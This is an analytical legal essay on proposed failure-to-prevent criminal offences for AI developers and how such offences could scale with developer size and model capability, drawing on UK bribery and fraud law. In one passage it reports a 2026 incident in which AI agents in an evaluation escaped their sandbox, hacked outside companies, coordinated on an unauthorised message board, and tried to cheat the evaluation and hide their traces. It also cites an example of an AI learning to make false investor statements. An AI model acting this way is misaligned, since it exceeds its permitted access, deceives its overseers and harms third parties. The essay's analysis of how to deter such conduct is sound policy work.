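# Scaling AI safety procedures to developer size and model capability in failure-to-prevent offences

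## Failure-to-prevent offences and the proposal to extend them to AI

A failure-to-prevent offence is a crime that only an organisation can commit. The organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits a specified crime, such as paying a bribe, and it cannot prove that it had proper procedures for preventing such crimes. The United Kingdom has three such offences, which cover bribery (Bribery Act 2010), the facilitation of tax evasion (Criminal Finances Act 2017) and fraud (Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023). None of them specifically covers harm by AI, and no legislature appears to have enacted one that does.

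*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, August 2026) proposes a failure-to-prevent offence for AI companies. Darryl Slabe is a research fellow at ERA Cambridge who earlier led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences as a policy adviser in Australia. He based his proposal on the UK fraud offence, which covers only large organisations, but did not say whether his offence would have the same limit, or what it would require of small developers if it covered them. The omission matters because AI developers range from companies with thousands of staff to groups of volunteers, and a developer's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is.

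### Why companies were hard to convict

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and a company has no mind of its own. English courts long dealt with this through the identification doctrine, under which a company was guilty only if somebody who counted as its "directing mind and will", usually a director, had the guilty state of mind. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022) recounts the leading case, Tesco v Nattrass, in which a Tesco store advertised a special offer on washing powder when it had only full-price packs to sell. The store manager was responsible for checking the display and had not put it right. Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions and shown due diligence. The House of Lords accepted this defence because a store manager was too junior for his failings to count as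 Tesco's own.

The same doctrine saved Barclays in 2018. The Serious Fraud Office alleged that the bank's chief executive, its chief finance officer and three others had conspired to commit fraud while raising capital during the 2008 financial crisis. For the purpose of the ruling the courts had to assume that the allegation was true. They still threw out the case against the bank, because the board had kept the final say and the two directors lacked "entire autonomy" to do the deal. (The four individuals who later stood trial won acquittals.)

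Company size therefore already mattered in English criminal law, but in a way that wrongly favoured large companies. The owner of a ten-person firm tends to know what is going on, so the firm can be convicted on the basis of the owner's guilt, whereas in a multinational the people who know are several layers below the board. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded that large companies could escape conviction for conduct that would get a small business convicted, and that the public was likely to see this as unfair.

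Parliament has since loosened the test. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, since 26 December 2023 a company has been liable for an economic crime that a senior manager commits, even if no "directing mind" took part. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended that rule to every kind of offence, and according to rradar it came into force on 29 June 2026. Whether someone is a senior manager depends on their function, not their job title. Withers, another law firm, expects the test to cover anyone who plays a significant role in decisions about how the whole organisation, or a substantial part of it, runs its activities. The change narrows the gap between large and small firms but doesn't close it. The Law Commission predicted this in 2022, reasoning that senior managers in a small firm work closer to any misconduct and are more likely to know of it.

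American federal law is broader. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), a company is criminally liable for the crimes of any employee who acts within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. But both the English and American rules require a human being to have committed the crime, and this requirement causes problems with AI.

### The parts of a failure-to-prevent offence

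To prove a failure-to-prevent offence, a prosecutor does not have to show that anyone senior in the company was guilty. One example is the fraud offence in section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, which has applied since September 2025, according to Mondaq.

The prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone committed the base offence, the underlying crime that the organisation failed to prevent. This must be a fraud listed in the Act, or helping to commit one. The individual fraudster need not have been convicted first. The fraudster must also be an associated person, which means an employee, agent or subsidiary of the organisation, or someone who otherwise performs services for it. A junior clerk or an outside contractor can qualify. The court considers all the circumstances of the relationship, not merely its label.

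The associated person must also have intended to benefit, directly or indirectly, the organisation or someone to whom they provide services on its behalf. A salesman who lies to customers mainly wants his commission, but he earns it by bringing in sales for the company, and the Law Commission thought that an offence should cover him. The requirement excludes an employee who pads her expenses, because the company is the victim and it would be odd to convict it. The tax offence has no such requirement. The associated person need only have been acting in the capacity of an employee, agent or service provider, a test that the Law Commission considered too broad to copy for fraud.

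Once the prosecutor has proved all this, the organisation is guilty unless it proves that, when the fraud took place, it had the prevention procedures that could reasonably be expected in all the circumstances, or that it was reasonable to have none. The later offences use the word "reasonable" where the Bribery Act uses "adequate". The Law Commission preferred "reasonable", since it is strange to call procedures adequate when they failed to stop a bribe, but it took the two words to mean much the same. Ministers must publish guidance on suitable procedures, and the guidance for bribery and tax is based on six principles.

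The organisation must prove its defence on the balance of probabilities, meaning it must show that it more likely than not had the right procedures. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence about the procedures is evenly balanced, the defence fails. GC100, which represented large companies in the consultation, objected that reversed burdens conflict with justice and fairness. The Law Commission gave four reasons for accepting this one. First, the prosecution must already have proved a crime to the full criminal standard, and that crime is some evidence that the procedures failed. Second, the company knows its own procedures better than anyone. Third, a conviction marks a lower degree of blame than a conviction for the fraud itself. Fourth, no one goes to prison, although an unlimited fine and the loss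 of public contracts can seriously harm a company.

### The gap that AI opens

None of these rules works well when software does the harmful act. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can prosecute it, and it has no state of mind for a court to examine. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that makes no proposals for reform, describes the risk of "liability gaps", where no person or company is liable for what an AI system has done. In one of its examples, a company leaves all its messages to investors to an AI system, which learns that false statements sell better and starts making them. Nobody at the company reads the messages before they go out. To convict the company of making misleading statements, a prosecutor would have to prove that it knew the statements were false or unreasonably took a risk it was aware of, and either could be hard to do.

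That prosecution would also fail under the fraud offence, because no associated person has committed a fraud. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) warns that a company's own use of AI might increase its exposure under section 199, but some person must still commit the base offence. The Law Commission noted that gaps may turn out to be rare, and that the law already leaves some harms for which no one is criminally responsible.

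Three years earlier, the Law Commission had considered an offence that seems more relevant to AI. The Criminal Law Reform Now Network wanted a failure-to-prevent offence added to the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the UK's hacking statute. The Commission saw merit in the idea because an employee might well hack to gain the employer an advantage, and an employer can reasonably be expected to have technical restrictions in place against it. It listed the offence as an option and suggested that the Home Office take it up in its own review of the 1990 Act.

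Events in July 2026 showed how far short that option would have fallen. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, and had reduced their safeguards for it. On Slabe's account, the agents escaped their sealed environment, reached the open internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other firm. They were trying to cheat on the evaluation and hide the traces. An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic then checked its own records and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed, and Meta made a similar disclosure.

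Instead of suing, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on larger ones. A failure-to-prevent-hacking offence based on the 2022 design would have given prosecutors no basis for a case either, because no OpenAI employee had hacked anyone and it makes no sense to ask whether the agents intended to benefit OpenAI.

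### Slabe's offence

Slabe proposes removing the elements of the offence that require a human wrongdoer. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, such as laboratory testing. The company would avoid conviction if it proved, on the balance of probabilities, that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent its system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it.

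The proposal drops the base offence because an AI system cannot commit one, and because prosecutors would otherwise have to fit a machine's behaviour into definitions written for people. It also drops the associated person, and instead links the company to the harm because it built the system and put it to use. Slabe describes the result as a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed. He wants it to be a criminal offence because damages "only move money between two parties", whereas a conviction condemns the company publicly and can support orders to withdraw a model or run a compliance programme under supervision.

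For American readers he points to United States v. Dotterweich (1943) and United States v. Park (1975), in which the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for what their employees had done, while allowing a defence for officers who were powerless to prevent it. Congress has also made it a crime wilfully to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. Punishing a bad compliance system is therefore not new to American law, though none of these precedents combines a corporate defendant, a machine's act and a reversed burden of proof.

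Slabe's design has a drawback that he does not discuss. Under the existing offences, nobody examines a company's procedures unless someone has committed the base offence. Under his proposal, only the harm threshold limits which cases are examined, and he gives neither a figure for it nor a list of the harms that count. A trading program that loses its clients' savings causes harm, as does a coding assistant that deletes a customer's database, even if nobody has committed a crime. The Law Commission rejected a general offence of failing to prevent crime because companies would have had to look for an enormous variety of offending. Slabe's duty is narrower because it covers only AI systems, but wider because it includes harm that is not criminal.

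The reversed burden is also harder to defend. Of the Law Commission's four reasons, the one about the company's knowledge of its own procedures applies strongly to AI, because outsiders can see very little of how a laboratory tests its models. The point about prison also applies, as long as only organisations can be charged. The other two do not, because the prosecution would no longer have proved a crime before the burden shifted, and there is no more serious offence to make a conviction look mild by comparison. A legislature might answer this objection by setting a high harm threshold, or by listing harms so serious that a company should have to explain them.

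Dropping the requirement of an intended benefit is easier to justify. The Law Commission itself was willing to drop it in a possible offence of failing to prevent the neglect of people in care, because a care home rarely gains from a particular act of neglect, even when its cost-cutting made neglect more likely. Similarly, an AI laboratory could gain nothing from a particular harm, even when its hurried safety tests made that harm more likely.

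The offence still requires proof of causation, which raises a difficulty that the Law Commission described in 2025. If nobody knows why a system did what it did, it may be hard to prove that the harm would not have happened but for something the defendant did, and the defendant may argue that an unpredicted output broke the chain of causation. Slabe's proposal eases this difficulty by requiring the prosecutor to connect the harm only to the company's system, not to any particular decision. This works when one company trains, runs and controls the system, but less well when several companies are involved.

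The wording of the defence also resembles that in Tesco, the washing-powder case, where the terms were "reasonable precautions" and "due diligence". Tesco won because the lapse was a subordinate's. Anthropic attributed its three intrusions to test environments left unsealed "due to a misunderstanding". A large laboratory could argue that its system of precautions was sound and that one team had misapplied it, but a firm of eight people could hardly do so. Unless the statute specifies whose diligence counts, the defence could again favour large companies.

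### Rival proposals

Slabe was responding to two legal scholars in particular. One of them, Mihailis Diamantis, would revise the existing American doctrine. Where a firm controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the system's conduct as the firm's, much as it treats an employee's. Slabe objects that the firm's guilt would then not depend on the quality of its safeguards. The proposal also still requires a guilty mind, which Diamantis would infer from patterns of harmful conduct, and such a pattern may be expensive and difficult to prove.

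Gabriel Weil would rely on civil law. He classes developing the most advanced AI with keeping wild animals, so a developer would pay for the damage however careful it had been. Slabe accepts much of this where the aim is compensation, but resists strict liability in criminal law. He argues that convicting a company that could show it did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses and deter useful work along with reckless work. This is a fair argument, but it assumes that careful companies can readily prove their care. Proving it requires records, test results and lawyers, which are a greater burden for a small developer than for a large one.

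Other proposals were circulating in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model bill that would make developers of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, strictly liable for catastrophic harm, on the view that the public cannot trust the most powerful companies to take reasonable care. DT Next's editorial *Product liability* urges victims to start suing under existing law and legislatures to consider a stricter standard. Two opinion pieces from Common Dreams, *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) and *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them*, argue that prosecutors should instead use existing criminal law. Both want executives to fear being prosecuted personally, but for most existing crimes prosecutors would again have to prove a guilty mind.

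In Britain, Turney's *Failure to prevent online harms?* (2026) proposes criminal and civil failure-to-prevent models for online harms, the closest academic proposal to Slabe's. In March 2026, the House of Lords approved a blunter measure, a set of amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content (RPC, *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, 2026). Figueiredo's *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026) reported the following month that members of Parliament had rejected the idea.

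The choice among these approaches determines how far the law can adjust for a developer's size. Under strict liability, or under Diamantis's rule of attribution, a court never has to decide what precautions a company of eight people should have taken. The Future of Life Institute's bill therefore has to distinguish between developers mainly through its definition of a frontier developer. In a trial for a failure-to-prevent offence, the precautions are the central issue, so someone has to decide what was reasonable for that particular defendant.

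### Where size and capability can enter the offence

A legislature could use developer size or model capability to decide who an AI offence covers, what procedures the defence requires, or how heavy the penalty is.

A scope threshold exempts developers below it from the offence, whatever their systems do. Developers can tell in advance whether they are covered, but one just below the threshold has no duty at all under the offence. With a graded defence, the offence covers every developer, and the required procedures vary with risk, size and circumstances. This avoids a sharp cutoff but leaves a small developer to find out at trial what was reasonable. If only the penalty is scaled, the adjustment comes after conviction, so it does the least to help a developer decide what to do beforehand, and the conviction carries a stigma even if the fine is small.

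According to Latham & Watkins' *Comparison of UK “Failure to Prevent” Offences* (2024), the existing UK bribery and tax offences apply to companies and partnerships of all sizes, while the fraud offence applies only to large ones. In the Law Commission's consultation, a committee of City of London lawyers suggested a threshold based on revenue or number of employees, and many respondents suggested one based on the amount of money or harm involved. Slabe adopted a harm threshold, which exempts developers whose systems have done little damage but not small developers whose systems have done a lot.

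There are four main candidates for what to measure. Company size (staff, turnover or assets) is easy to read from accounts and indicates what precautions a developer can afford. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate it before release, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, though better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute. Capability is what the model can do, especially dangerous things such as finding weaknesses in other people's software. It is the measure most directly related to the risk, but someone has to test for it, and a poor test can miss dangerous capabilities. Deployment reach is the number of people or businesses that use a system and the range of settings they use it in. The Hugging Face intrusion is a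 reason not to rely on reach alone, because the agents were in an internal test and were not serving customers.

Two technical facts complicate all four measures. The first is that a developer cannot recall a model once it has published the model's weights, or parameters, the very large number of numerical values set during training. While the weights are private, customers send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can watch for abuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Once they are published, anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and alter the model, which is then described as open-weight. The second fact is that altering a model can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. This is usually done by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller body of material. Fine-tuning also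 has harmless uses, such as the Law Commission's example of training a model on sample texts so that it imitates a writing style.

Six invented developers will serve to test each way of scaling the offence.

| Developer | People | Money | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | 5,000 staff | $50bn revenue; $20bn spent on AI development over three years | Closed; 5×10²⁶ FLOP |
| Pre-revenue lab | 40 staff | No revenue; $2bn in assets | 2×10²⁶ FLOP |
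| Open-weight lab | 300 staff | £75m turnover | Published; 5×10²⁴ FLOP |
| Fine-tuner | 8 staff | £0.5m turnover | The open-weight lab's model, modified with 10²⁰ FLOP in a way that weakens its safeguards |
| University | 6,000 staff | £800m income | Published; 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Volunteer group | Unincorporated volunteers | Donated compute | Published; 3×10²³ FLOP |

The six developers rank differently depending on the measure. The university has the most staff, but it trained its model with one five-hundredth of the large lab's compute. The pre-revenue lab has few staff, but it trained the second-largest model. A test based on turnover would rank it joint last with the volunteers.

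The fine-tuner is the hardest to classify. It has a tiny staff and turnover, and it used one fifty-thousandth of the compute that the open-weight lab used for the original model. It is also the only one of the six that has made an existing model less safe. If that model then causes serious damage, Slabe's offence would apply to whoever "developed and deployed" the system. But the open-weight lab did most of the development, the fine-tuner removed the protection, and a third party may be running the system.

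## The Bribery Act, which covers firms of every size

Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010 was the UK's first failure-to-prevent offence and has no size threshold. It applies to any company or partnership formed in the UK that carries on a business, and to any foreign one that does part of its business there. A global bank and a two-person import company face the same offence and can raise the same defence of "adequate procedures", with any adjustment for size made when deciding whether a firm's procedures were adequate.

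The Ministry of Justice's memorandum to Parliament, *Bribery Act 2010* (2018), explains that the government included a full defence because even robust measures can't stop an employee who is determined to bribe. The Act encourages firms to have procedures but does not require them to.

Parliament did not define "adequate" but required ministers to publish guidance, which the Ministry of Justice issued in March 2011 as *The Bribery Act 2010*. Kenneth Clarke, then justice secretary, assured small firms in the foreword that preventing bribery was largely common sense. The guidance has six principles: proportionate procedures, commitment from top management, risk assessment, due diligence (checking the people who will act for the firm), communication and training, and monitoring and review.

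### Proportionate procedures

Under the first principle, a firm's procedures should be proportionate to the bribery risks it faces and to the nature, scale and complexity of its activities. They should also be clear, practical and properly enforced. The firm has to begin with a risk assessment, because its procedures depend on the risks it finds. The ministry accepted that risk depends partly on size, but warned that some small organisations face significant risks and need more extensive procedures than other small organisations. It thought even these were unlikely to need procedures as extensive as those of a large multinational.

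Proportionality also applies to each of a firm's relationships separately. A firm needs no procedures for an associated person who poses no risk, but may need extensive ones for an agent who negotiates with foreign officials. The ministry expected a court to focus on the procedures aimed at whoever paid the bribe, and to consider how much control the firm had over that person. Excellent training at head office would therefore do little to help a firm if the bribe was paid by an agent abroad whom nobody had checked.

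Size most clearly affects the form that procedures take. A very small business may be able to rely on regular oral briefings, while a large one needs extensive written material. The managers of a small firm may have to design and run the procedures themselves, whereas a multinational's board sets the policy and has managers carry it out.

One of the hypothetical cases appended to the guidance shows what a lighter procedure looks like. A small UK company imports perishable produce from a foreign country and sells finished goods there. Its bribery risks arise entirely from its agents and their dealings with local businessmen and officials. It gets a new opportunity through an agent it has not used before, and has to reach an agreement quickly. The ministry suggested that the company could:

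- ask its business contacts or a local chamber of commerce about the agent, and search the internet;
- obtain references and a financial statement, and read the agent's CV for suitable experience;
- think about how to pay the agent, and how to make sure that the agent obeys the rules on dealing with officials;
- make the contract renewable every year or so, and visit the country periodically.

In another case, a medium-to-large manufacturer appoints an agent to help it win a government contract. The suggested steps include sending a formal questionnaire, researching everyone who controls the agent's company, verifying the answers with the foreign authorities, and reviewing the agent's own anti-bribery policies. Both firms are trying to find out who the agent is and whether the arrangement makes commercial sense, but the small firm can do most of this in a few days by phone and online search.

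Neither list is a safe harbour. The ministry presented the cases as illustrations outside the statutory guidance, and said that departing from its suggestions would not in itself create a presumption against a firm. A court decides whether a particular set of procedures was adequate.

### Skansen Interiors

Skansen Interiors, the first company to contest a section 7 prosecution, was small. It refurbished offices, mainly in London, and its staff of about 30 worked in a single open-plan room. In 2013 it won two contracts worth £6m in total, and it paid £10,000 to a project manager at the firm that had invited the tenders. The fullest account is *The Jury is Out on Compliance in the First Test*, by Qureshi, Fernandez and Wilkinson, who worked at the law firm that defended the company.

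A new chief executive arrived in January 2014, heard about the arrangement and began an internal investigation. He found that the company had no anti-bribery policy and introduced one. The managing director agreed to follow it, but a few days later tried to make a further payment of £29,000. The company stopped the payment, dismissed him and reported the matter to the police. The company became dormant later that year, but the Crown Prosecution Service still charged it, justifying the expense by saying that a conviction would "send a message" to others in the industry.

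Skansen essentially relied on the first principle in its defence. It argued that a small, local business did not need sophisticated controls, and that its staff did not need a detailed policy to tell them not to pay bribes. It also argued that its existing safeguards were adequate. It had policies on dealing honestly with third parties, one of which was laminated and hung on the office walls. Invoices had to pass several levels of approval, the contracts prohibited bribery, and the company had stopped the largest payment.

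The prosecutor replied that nobody had checked whether staff read the policies, and that the company had done nothing in response to the Bribery Act. No one was explicitly responsible for preventing bribery, and the company had few records of any effort to prevent it. The jury convicted on 21 February 2018 (Simmons & Simmons, *First contested UK prosecution for failing to prevent bribery leads to conviction*, 2018). Because Skansen was dormant and had no assets, the judge could only impose an absolute discharge, which is a conviction without punishment.

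The company's lack of money may have made a conviction more likely. In MLex's *Skansen was charged with bribery in UK despite self-reporting, former CEO says*, the former chief executive said a plea deal had been in prospect, but prosecutors decided against it because the company was dormant and could not pay a fine. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that small companies are generally more exposed to prosecution because they cannot argue that a conviction would put large numbers of people out of work.

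Juries give no reasons, so the case is weak evidence of what counts as adequate. The jurors may have found the policies too vague. They may equally have been influenced by the managing director's involvement, and by the senior managers who approved the false invoices and told the accounts team to move them to an unrelated budget code. Approval by senior managers does not protect a firm against misconduct by those same managers, and a firm of 30 people may have no one else to approve invoices.

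Most of the prosecutor's complaints concerned things that cost very little. The new chief executive had emailed his policy to all staff, made them click a button to accept it, and kept the replies. Skansen is therefore weak evidence that section 7 demands more than a small firm can afford. But it does expose a weakness in informal procedures. The ministry had told very small businesses that oral briefings might be enough, but a company that bears the burden of proof may have to show, years later, that the briefings took place.

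### How other small firms responded

*Insight into awareness and impact of the Bribery Act 2010* (Warren, Large and Tweddle, 2015) reports a survey of 500 small and medium-sized enterprises, carried out for the government in January 2014. All the firms had no more than 250 employees and either exported or were considering it, which ought to have made them more alert to bribery than most firms.

| Employees | Aware of the Act or the offence | Had assessed the risk | Had procedures | Mean spending on procedures |
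|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 52% | 20% | 29% | £1,030 |
| 10–49 | 66% | 34% | 43% | £2,410 |
| 50–250 | 84% | 50% | 60% | £4,610 |
| All | 66% | 33% | 42% | £2,730 |

Only a third of the firms had taken what the ministry regarded as the necessary first step, and only 64 of the 500 had read any of its guidance. The figure of 42% for firms with procedures also overstates how much they had done, because Warren and colleagues counted anything that a firm thought helped to prevent bribery. For nearly all of these firms, the procedures included ordinary financial controls such as bookkeeping, and fewer than half had a written policy that staff signed. By this broad definition, Skansen could truthfully have said in 2013 that it had procedures.

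The average spending figures are rough because they exclude firms whose procedures cost nothing, and only 83 firms could give a figure. They still suggest that even a rule that allows for size can cost the smallest firms more per employee. The average works out at at least £114 per employee for the smallest firms and at most £92 for medium-sized firms.

A House of Lords committee reviewed the Act in 2018 and 2019. According to UK Parliament's *Bribery Act 2010 “an exemplary piece of legislation”, say Lords Committee* (2019), it thought the Act was working well and was an example to other countries. But it wanted more help for small firms. In recommendations reproduced in the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords Select Committee*, the committee asked the ministry to suggest procedures that would probably give a small or medium-sized firm a good defence. It also wanted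 the guidance to make clear that every business needs a risk assessment, and that all but the smallest are likely to need tailored procedures and staff trained to follow them.

The government refused because it did not think it right for ministers or prosecutors to suggest procedures that would be likely to succeed in court. It directed small firms to lawyers, compliance professionals and trade bodies. This is a defensible view of the government's role, but it leaves a graded defence uncertain for the firms least able to pay for advice.

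In practice, prosecutors' priorities protect most small firms. Fieldfisher's *Government response to Bribery Act scrutiny committee* reports the government's confirmation that the Act would continue to apply to small and medium-sized firms, but that enforcement concentrates on high-value international deals, where mostly the largest businesses operate. An AI offence could not safely depend on the same kind of informal exemption if a small developer can do as much damage as a large one. (When Parliament created the fraud offence in 2023, it exempted smaller firms openly.)

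The committee considered whether "adequate" sets a higher standard than "reasonable in all the circumstances". It took the view that the two mean much the same but that "reasonable" is the better word for a new offence, as the Law Commission also did in 2022. The government agreed that a company with reasonable procedures would be very unlikely to fail under section 7. In a Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Bribery Act 2010* (2021), however, Baroness Bowles recalled that peers debating the Bribery Bill had rejected "reasonable in all circumstances" as too high a standard, and "adequate" was meant to be the lower one.

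The choice between "adequate" and "reasonable in all the circumstances" could matter more for an AI offence than for bribery. "Adequate" suggests comparing the procedures with the danger, while "reasonable in all the circumstances" more readily allows a court to consider the defendant's own circumstances, including how much money it has. The two wordings will usually lead to the same result in a bribery case, but they might not for a small company with a dangerous model.

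### Whether procedures should follow risk or means

A company with more agents, in more countries, bidding for larger contracts, usually has both more occasions for bribery and more money to spend on preventing it. The ministry therefore rarely had to choose between fitting procedures to a firm's risks and fitting them to its resources. Its 2018 memorandum contrasts a small organisation facing low to medium risks with a multinational operating in many high-risk regions, and the minister's foreword to the 2015 survey makes much the same contrast. Neither document discusses a small organisation facing high risks.

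This case matters most with AI. The pre-revenue lab is tiny beside the large lab, but its model could be nearly as dangerous. It is unclear how the first principle applies to such a company, because its risks call for heavy procedures, while its "scale" might mean 40 people or 2×10²⁶ FLOP. The lab's lawyers would presumably argue, as Skansen's did, that its procedures suited a company of its size. They could cite the ministry's view that small organisations are unlikely to need what a multinational needs, which is a sensible presumption about bribery but a bad one about AI.

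British health and safety law deals with the same conflict by giving priority to risk. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff, and others affected by the business, so far as is "reasonably practicable". An employer on trial must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The usual authority on the phrase is Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), which concerned a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

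The employer's wealth is not part of this calculation. In R v F Howe & Son (Engineers) (1998), the Court of Appeal stated that a company's size and financial strength cannot affect the degree of care that safety requires, though its means do affect the fine. A three-person roofing firm can't use the expense of scaffolding to justify sending people up without protection, and it should turn down a job it can't afford to do safely.

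An AI offence that adopted this test need not restrict AI development to rich companies, because many useful controls cost little. Examples include disconnecting a test machine from the internet, keeping logs, and naming someone who can stop a training run. A small firm can also limit what it does. Just as an exporter with doubts about an agent can turn down the contract, an AI developer can train a smaller model, keep the weights private, restrict who uses the system, or build on a model that someone else has already tested and still monitors.

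These replies don't fully answer the objection. Specialist tests for help with weapons are expensive for developers of any size, as is security good enough to keep a hostile state from stealing the weights. A developer whose model needs these controls but who can't afford them would have to stop. This seems the right result for harms on that scale, since victims are hurt just as badly when the company responsible is small. It would be too severe for minor harms, but the Edwards test already gives some relief there, because a smaller expense can be grossly disproportionate when the risk is small.

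A more serious difficulty is estimating the risk. Mining engineers had long experience of collapsing roadways, but well-informed people disagree widely about how likely a new model is to cause a disaster. A court could hardly settle that disagreement, so it would probably have to ask whether the developer had investigated the danger honestly and acted on what it found. The written risk assessment would then be the most important document in the case.

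For an AI offence, the best reading of the first principle is therefore that risk determines what the procedures must achieve, and the developer's size affects only how it achieves that. The produce importer's case already works this way.

### Procedures for the pre-revenue lab and the fine-tuner

The pre-revenue lab would need largely the same controls as the large lab. Before a major training run, and again before giving the model tools or network access, it should write down what the model might be able to do and what would prevent harm. It should test for dangerous abilities, and hire outside testers where its 40 staff lack the expertise. Someone other than the team that built a test environment should confirm that it is sealed, since unsealed environments led to Anthropic's three intrusions. The lab should monitor what its agents do and be able to shut them down at any hour.

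The small lab can do without much of the large lab's administration, such as a compliance department and layers of committees. The chief executive can brief the whole staff in one room, provided someone keeps a record. But staff need a way to raise concerns without going through the chief executive, perhaps with an outside director, because in a small company the person in the greatest hurry may also approve the safety tests. The lab has $2bn in assets, so lack of revenue would be a poor excuse for leaving any of this out.

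The fine-tuner, with its eight staff, cannot run a comparable programme. But its risk comes mainly from the modification that weakens the safeguards, so its procedures can concentrate on that. It should read the open-weight lab's safety documentation before it starts, then put the same set of dangerous requests to the original and modified models and compare how often each refuses. A basic comparison takes a few days' work and a small amount of computing, though it would not show how much the answers would really help a criminal.

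If the modified model refuses less often, the firm has several inexpensive options. It can add examples of proper refusals to its training data and repeat the test. It can keep the modified weights on its own servers, serve only customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and watch for misuse. If neither reduces the risk enough, it can decline to release the model. One named person should make the decision and keep a dated note of the test results and the reasons, which the firm could use as evidence before a jury.

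## The UK fraud offence, which covers only large organisations

Unlike the bribery offence, the fraud offence normally applies only to organisations that count as "large". A smaller organisation can't commit it, however careless it is or however much its victims lose. Large organisations have a graded defence much like the one for bribery. Slabe based his AI offence on the fraud offence, so a legislature that followed him might copy the size limit. That would exempt the pre-revenue lab, which trained the second-largest model of the six example developers.

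### How the test works

Under section 201 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, an organisation is large if it met at least two of these conditions in the financial year before the one in which the fraud took place:

- more than 250 employees;
- turnover of more than £36m;
- total assets of more than £18m.

The counting rules matter a good deal for AI companies. The number of employees is a monthly average of people with contracts of service, so it leaves out freelancers. Turnover is income from selling goods and services in the ordinary course of business, so it leaves out money raised from investors. Total assets means everything shown as an asset on the balance sheet, with no deduction for debts. A start-up that has raised a large sum from investors but sold nothing therefore has no turnover, and the money counts only towards its assets.

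A parent company has to add its subsidiaries' figures to its own. Section 202 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* applies the same three limits to the group as a whole, but the two financial limits rise to £43.2m and £21.6m if the accounts have not cancelled out dealings between group companies. According to the Home Office's guidance on the Act, subsidiaries anywhere in the world count, but franchises, suppliers and networks of partnerships do not.

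Prosecutors can also charge a small subsidiary of a large company if one of its employees commits a fraud to benefit the subsidiary. On the same principle, an AI offence would cover a 20-person AI subsidiary of a supermarket chain and exempt an independent 20-person firm selling an identical product. This is defensible if the aim is to spare firms that can't afford lawyers, since the subsidiary can use its parent's, but the two products are equally dangerous.

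The offence also affects other small firms through their contracts. According to the guidance, they may be associated persons of the large organisations they work for, and those organisations may impose requirements on them. If a bank hired the fine-tuner to adapt a model for its call centre and could be prosecuted for what went wrong, it would have good reason to demand tests and records. The fine-tuner could lose the contract but would not risk conviction. A fine-tuner that simply posts its model online has no large client to impose such requirements.

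### The parliamentary dispute of 2023

The exemption for smaller firms almost failed to become law. When the government added the fraud offence to its bill in the House of Lords, it exempted smaller firms. On 27 June 2023 peers voted by 179 to 176 to remove the exemption, according to UK Parliament's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Bill completes parliamentary scrutiny* (2023). According to the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption's *Peers defeat government on key amendments to the ECCTB* (2023), the amendment also provided for special guidance on what could reasonably be expected of small firms, especially the very smallest. This approach would have been close to the Bribery Act's.

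The Commons restored the exemption on 4 September. In the debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Bill Debate* (2023), the business minister Kevin Hollinrake said that covering every firm would cost £4bn. Critics objected that 99% of companies would be exempt. Hollinrake replied that the number of companies was the wrong measure, because the organisations covered accounted for half of all economic activity.

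Sir Jeremy Wright, a former attorney general, asked why small firms needed an exemption when the defence already depended on what was reasonable "in all the circumstances". A firm's size and capacity would surely be among those circumstances. Richard Fuller, a fellow Conservative, replied that a defence left to the courts to interpret protects firms poorly, because they will take the most cautious view of what it requires and spend accordingly. This is a serious argument for a scope threshold, but the 2014 survey on the Bribery Act gives it little support, because most of the firms surveyed had no anti-bribery procedures.

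Another former law officer, Sir Robert Buckland, asked why the bribery and tax offences had no threshold. Hollinrake answered that fraud is more complicated to prevent, so the burden would be heavier. Spotlight on Corruption (2023) had already pointed out that critics made similar predictions about the Bribery Act, including that it would make exporting harder for small firms. It also noted that the government, in its own assessment, expected "reasonable" procedures to be less burdensome than "adequate" ones.

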